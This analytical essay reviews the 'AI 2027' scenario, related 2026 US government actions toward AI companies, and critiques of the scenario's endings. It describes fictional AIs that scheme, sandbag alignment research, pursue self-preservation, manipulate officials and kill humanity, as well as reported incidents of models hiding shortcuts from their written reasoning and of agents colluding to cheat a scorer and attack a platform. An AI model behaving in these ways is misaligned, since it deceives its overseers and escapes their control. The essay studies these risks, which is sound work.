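In the scenario, the US Defense Department begins hiring OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. The contract is public, but OpenBrain says little about it. When the company decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2, the only people who know the model's full capabilities, apart from Chinese spies, are 200 of its staff and 50 government officials. Of the 200 staff, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 work on alignment.

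OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because the executive branch is practically the only body that could stop it. "AI 2027" predicts that Congress and the courts will be too slow and too poorly informed. A friendly White House can also cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps hold back competitors. In February, officials discuss nationalising the company, but the President's advisers from the technology industry say this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The President puts off the decision and adds security requirements to the defence contract instead.

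After the theft, military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team. In May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the company's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their roles or their jobs. So do people sympathetic to AI safety, who might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain loses some of the employees most likely to object to a dangerous model, when the race already makes objections unwelcome.

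By August the White House is wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also has a contingency plan to take rival companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry. The transfer would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

US allies and the public learn very little about OpenBrain's internal models. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only external release as deployment, so Britain knows nothing about the models OpenBrain uses in-house. The US waits until August to give its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3. The public gets Agent-3-mini in July but doesn't know how far ahead the company's internal models are.

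### What Washington did in 2026

In early 2026, the real US government fell out with Anthropic, a leading AI company, over the use of its models. Anthropic wanted to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. According to Kahn, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work. In the scenario, OpenBrain has no such dispute with the government, which backs the company with the best model.

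On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order specifies that the section on the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing.

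Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says that Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, raising fears of Chinese access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the danger. The company understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which it said other public models could also do.

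The government lifted the controls within three weeks, and Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners, while objecting to this becoming "the long-term default". A wider launch was approved in July.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Companies can refuse to take part, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. This is persuasive about the summer of 2026, when OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request. It is harder to judge how the system works now, because the administration finished the framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions*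 (2026) still listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

AI 2027 was right that the executive branch could act against a leading company almost overnight, without Congress. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and complied that night. The ban on foreign staff resembles OpenBrain's security clearance requirements, although OpenBrain can manage with fewer people because AI does most of its research. The critic Gary Marcus warned that the real order would encourage Chinese-born researchers to go home.

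But the June order ties early government access to a planned release, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, so the 30-day period might never begin. In the scenario, officials know about Agent-2 because OpenBrain chooses to tell them.

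## Agent-4's misalignment and the two endings

By September 2027, OpenBrain knows very little about Agent-4's goals, which limits what it can tell officials. AI 2027 describes Agent-4 as adversarially misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those in the Spec and it is willing to scheme against the company to achieve its own. This misalignment is an unintended result of how OpenBrain trains its models.

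### How training changes the model's goals

The AI Futures Project is unsure which goals an advanced AI would develop, but it describes one possible path in detail. OpenBrain first trains Agent-3 to behave like a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works. Then it trains the model to complete long, difficult tasks, and the rewards for success gradually distort the assistant's character. The model might stop counting a convenient turn of phrase as dishonest, or decide that a lie is acceptable if it helps to finish a task. It also learns that information, resources and people's goodwill are useful for almost any task. At first it pursues them to help its users. But reasoning from that aim every time takes computing power, so training gradually removes this step, and the model ends up wanting them for their own sake.

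OpenBrain rewards honesty, but can check it only in narrow areas, such as well-defined machine learning problems. Elsewhere, training rewards convincing falsehoods as much as true statements. The company catches Agent-3 fabricating results less often as training goes on, but can't tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

Agent-3 is misaligned but isn't plotting anything. It mostly does what looks good to OpenBrain. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then gets far more training on difficult tasks. It comes to want to do AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who wants profit and sees regulations as an annoying constraint. Agent-4 cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects, although AI 2027 says a model like this could well care about humans to some extent. This uncertainty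 matters because even slight concern might be enough to stop a very powerful AI from killing everyone.

Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because OpenBrain starts and stops them all the time. But the collection as a whole tries to preserve itself and expand, much as a company does.

### Neuralese and readable reasoning

OpenBrain's earlier models reason in a written chain of thought, which people can read but which limits how much information the models can carry from one step to the next. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, each one it writes carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information. This is roughly the size of a single number inside the model, and the model's layers pass thousands of such numbers to one another. Agent-3 can feed those numbers straight back into its early layers without turning them into words. This method,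 called neuralese, lets it carry more than 1,000 times as much information between steps. To find out what Agent-3 is thinking, researchers have to ask it for a summary or try to interpret the numbers with limited tools.

AI 2027 says that, as far as was known when it came out, no leading company used neuralese in its best models. It suggests that this may be because neuralese makes training less efficient. With ordinary text, a company can train a model on every word of a sentence at once, because the preceding words are already known, but with neuralese each step has to wait for the one before it. AI 2027 predicts that better techniques will make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027. It adds that companies could also lose sight of their models' reasoning by training the written version to look nice.

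Google came across a version of this second problem in 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published that October, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated how much it had improved.

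Google's model is still a long way from Agent-4, since it only left shortcuts on its tasks out of its reasoning, whereas Agent-4 conceals a long-term plan. The model may not have meant to conceal anything, because the penalty would favour leaving the shortcuts out whatever it intended. Google also found the mistake, and it gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. AI 2027 predicts that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the scenario would be considerably more optimistic.

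### The case against Agent-4

Agent-4 plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec. Agent-4 does most of its work as instructed, but holds back on the small part of alignment research that might fix or expose its misalignment.

OpenBrain's safety team notices that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it. This is odd unless the model was using some of its ability to do those tasks badly. The team's probes, which detect particular topics in a model's internal activity, often pick up thoughts about deception and takeover, but they are prone to false alarms. The team has also deliberately built misaligned models and found that OpenBrain's training doesn't reliably fix them. This suggests that the company's methods might well miss scheming by Agent-4, but it doesn't show that Agent-4 is scheming.

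Few people can judge Agent-4's alignment, since only about ten researchers in the secret project have a year or more of experience in aligning superhuman AI. Copies of Agent-3 check Agent-4's work, but Agent-4 is much smarter, and its neuralese is as foreign to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that a real company would fail to catch such a model.

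### Real agents that worked together

In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents cooperated in ways that nobody had authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and the safety group Redwood Research found when they investigated. About 1,200 agents, working in separate environments on a test of hacking ability, used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents recruited others to end their own runs early and gather information for the group, which resembles how Agent-4's copies accept being shut down while the collective pursues its goals.

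But these agents were trying to get a good score on a test OpenAI had set. The investigation doesn't describe any plan to shape future models, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They also reasoned in words, so the investigators could read why each one had joined in. If the agents had reasoned in neuralese, the investigators would have had much less evidence of their motives.

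The investigation was also small. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific (2026), and looked mostly at a single week. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts, although that model had a minor role in the incident. In one case, its summary understated an agent's malicious behaviour. OpenBrain has a similar problem on a larger scale when it uses Agent-3 to check Agent-4.

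### The Oversight Committee votes

In October 2027 of the scenario, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders demand a pause. The White House, already worried that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful, sets up the Oversight Committee, on which government employees sit alongside the company's leaders. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when OpenBrain's staff protest.

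The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, the committee has the same evidence, but public pressure and their own fear lead two of the ten members to vote the other way, making it 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

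### The race ending

OpenBrain revises the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little. The warning signs go away, but the misalignment doesn't.

Agent-4 now has its own alignment problem, because it needs a successor that shares its goals, and those goals are a mix of conflicting drives. It puts off most of the difficulty by giving Agent-5 the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. In November, Agent-4 understands its own workings well enough to rewrite much of itself as efficient code, and the result is Agent-5. OpenBrain relies mainly on Agent-2 to monitor the new model, since Agent-3 and Agent-4 now cost more to run than Agent-5.

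Agent-5 wins officials' trust largely by giving them better and faster advice than anyone else can. It also makes sure the evidence they see is reassuring. The AI Futures Project argues that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical lobbyist, because many of these officials already believe that the AI is safe and that they are winning. It deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into anything. This seems right, and it makes this part of the story more believable than if it depended on mind control. When China offers major concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are ahead, and he agrees with them.

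December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could still have taken back control. During 2028, both countries hand more of their military and industry to AIs, and each country's AI warns that the other side is arming. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, supposedly built to help everyone flourish. Consensus-1 actually serves the two misaligned AIs. It presides over a rich and peaceful world until mid-2030, when it decides that people are in the way of its expansion and kills them with biological weapons.

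### Buterin's objection

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that this ending assumes offensive technology advances while defensive technology does not. He argued that if the world's strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings. An attack with biological weapons would then be very dangerous but unlikely to wipe out humanity so neatly. Buterin wants more technology that protects people directly, and AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to them. He also worries about the common assumption that the only safe path is to build one dominant AI and make sure it is aligned.

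Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes much of this. He expects a real takeover to be messier than the one in the story, agrees that slower progress would leave more time for defence, and shares the worry about a single dominant AI. His main reply is that somebody has to build the defences. In the race ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the best AIs are all on the same side. They could publicly fund some defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them.

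Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, was more hopeful. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the best defensive projects and become suspicious if the AI's own list left out a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that enough of them would agree on what such an omission meant. Davidson also argued that if a takeover requires years of building, a defender six months behind might still be in time.

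Buterin's criticism of the final attack is persuasive, but his alternative needs a capable AI that is on humanity's side. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned model. The first condition looked realistic in early 2026, when he and Lifland judged the top companies to be less than three months apart. The second is harder to meet. Companies train their models in similar ways, so the models might all be misaligned, and several misaligned AIs might prefer to cooperate and divide the gains. Kokotajlo also expected that aligning a model would delay a company by more than three months, so the company with the trustworthy AI could easily have fallen behind.

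### The slowdown ending

After voting to slow down, the committee cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies exchange thoughts, so they have to write to each other in English. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times the expertise it had before. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its research, and the copies contradict one another. Agent-4 turns out to have mostly worked out how to understand the inner workings of AI models, and to have hidden this so that it could use the knowledge on Agent-5. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

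Its replacement, Safer-1, thinks in English, and OpenBrain doesn't train those thoughts to look nice. This makes it much less capable. Its progress multiplier is 20, slightly below what OpenBrain had in August, while Agent-4's is 70. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is much the same as before, but researchers would quickly notice any serious plotting. They can also see exactly how it is misaligned. They try many training methods, read the resulting models' thoughts and compare them with the Spec. They might also spend about 40% of the computing budget on alignment training instead of 1%. By January 2028 this work has produced Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned.

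OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay, and by December DeepCent's AI is about as good. To keep OpenBrain from falling behind, the President uses the Defense Production Act, as officials had planned in August. He effectively closes the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises to 50%. The companies' leaders accept this because they get a place in the new project.

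OpenBrain has to take more on trust with the later models. People can't fully follow how Safer-3 thinks, although Safer-2 can. AIs write most of the safety case for the superintelligent Safer-4, and some researchers beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind. In this ending Safer-4 turns out to be loyal, but DeepCent's AI is misaligned and secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs design a Consensus-1 here as well, but this time the American one reports the whole conversation to the White House.

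The slowdown ending depends on alignment research moving faster than Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, expects. An aligned model arrives about three months after the vote, but in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that solving alignment would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year. His main reason was that a smart misaligned model might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to. Developers can't simply test for such a failure and fix it, as they can with most faults.

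### Who controls an aligned AI

Even if alignment works, someone has to decide what the AI is aligned to. By the end of 2027 the Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. A person who controlled the AIs could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to that person, and could then replace officials and soldiers with AIs that would never refuse an order.

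The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AIs. The Spec also tells the AIs not to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future models. These rules mainly protect the members from one another, and everyone else would have little protection if the members agreed among themselves. The committee keeps the 2028 election fair by giving both parties the same access to AI, partly because some members might otherwise talk to the press.

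The AI Futures Project doesn't expect this arrangement to last. Once people realise how much power the committee has, they will want it back, and the committee will have to either surrender it or use the AIs to keep it. The project finds both outcomes plausible. It thinks slowing down is a better choice than racing, but it doesn't endorse many of the actions in this ending and says the ending makes optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is.

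### The authors' alternative

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, describes Plan A, which its authors would like to happen instead. In this scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. AI companies make their research public, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders, so no single company is in OpenBrain's position. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", so outsiders can check their work.

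Each country would regulate its own companies and verify what the others were doing. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large datacentres that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one. The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race could start with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power and go much faster than the one the deal had prevented. The plan therefore calls for destroying datacentres built after the deal if the deal breaks down.

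Plan A is slower than AI 2027 but still fast. AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Kokotajlo still puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

The most obvious objection is that governments won't do it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, while Rodriguez and Cox give the range as 5–20%. He adds that the authors see about a 48% chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. On Friedman's figures, the chance that countries make such a deal and keep it in good order for a decade is about 2–8%. Kokotajlo answers in Axios that it is still worth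 recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to happen.

Séb Krier, another critic, thinks that Plan A settles too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues the opposite. That's a fair point, since a decade gives people far more time to notice mistakes than the few months in either ending of AI 2027. But if most of the world follows one agreement, there are fewer places to try something different. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* goes further and argues that the plan would fail by its authors' own standards and destroy things that the critic values.

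A fourth critic, whom the project paid to find weaknesses in the plan, objects to its focus on a race with China. The critic argues that AI will disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence arrives, which should make both governments cautious. The critic also argues that talk of an inevitable race could help cause one. Kokotajlo has partly moved towards this position. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He also expects this to slow China down, because much of its progress builds on American work.
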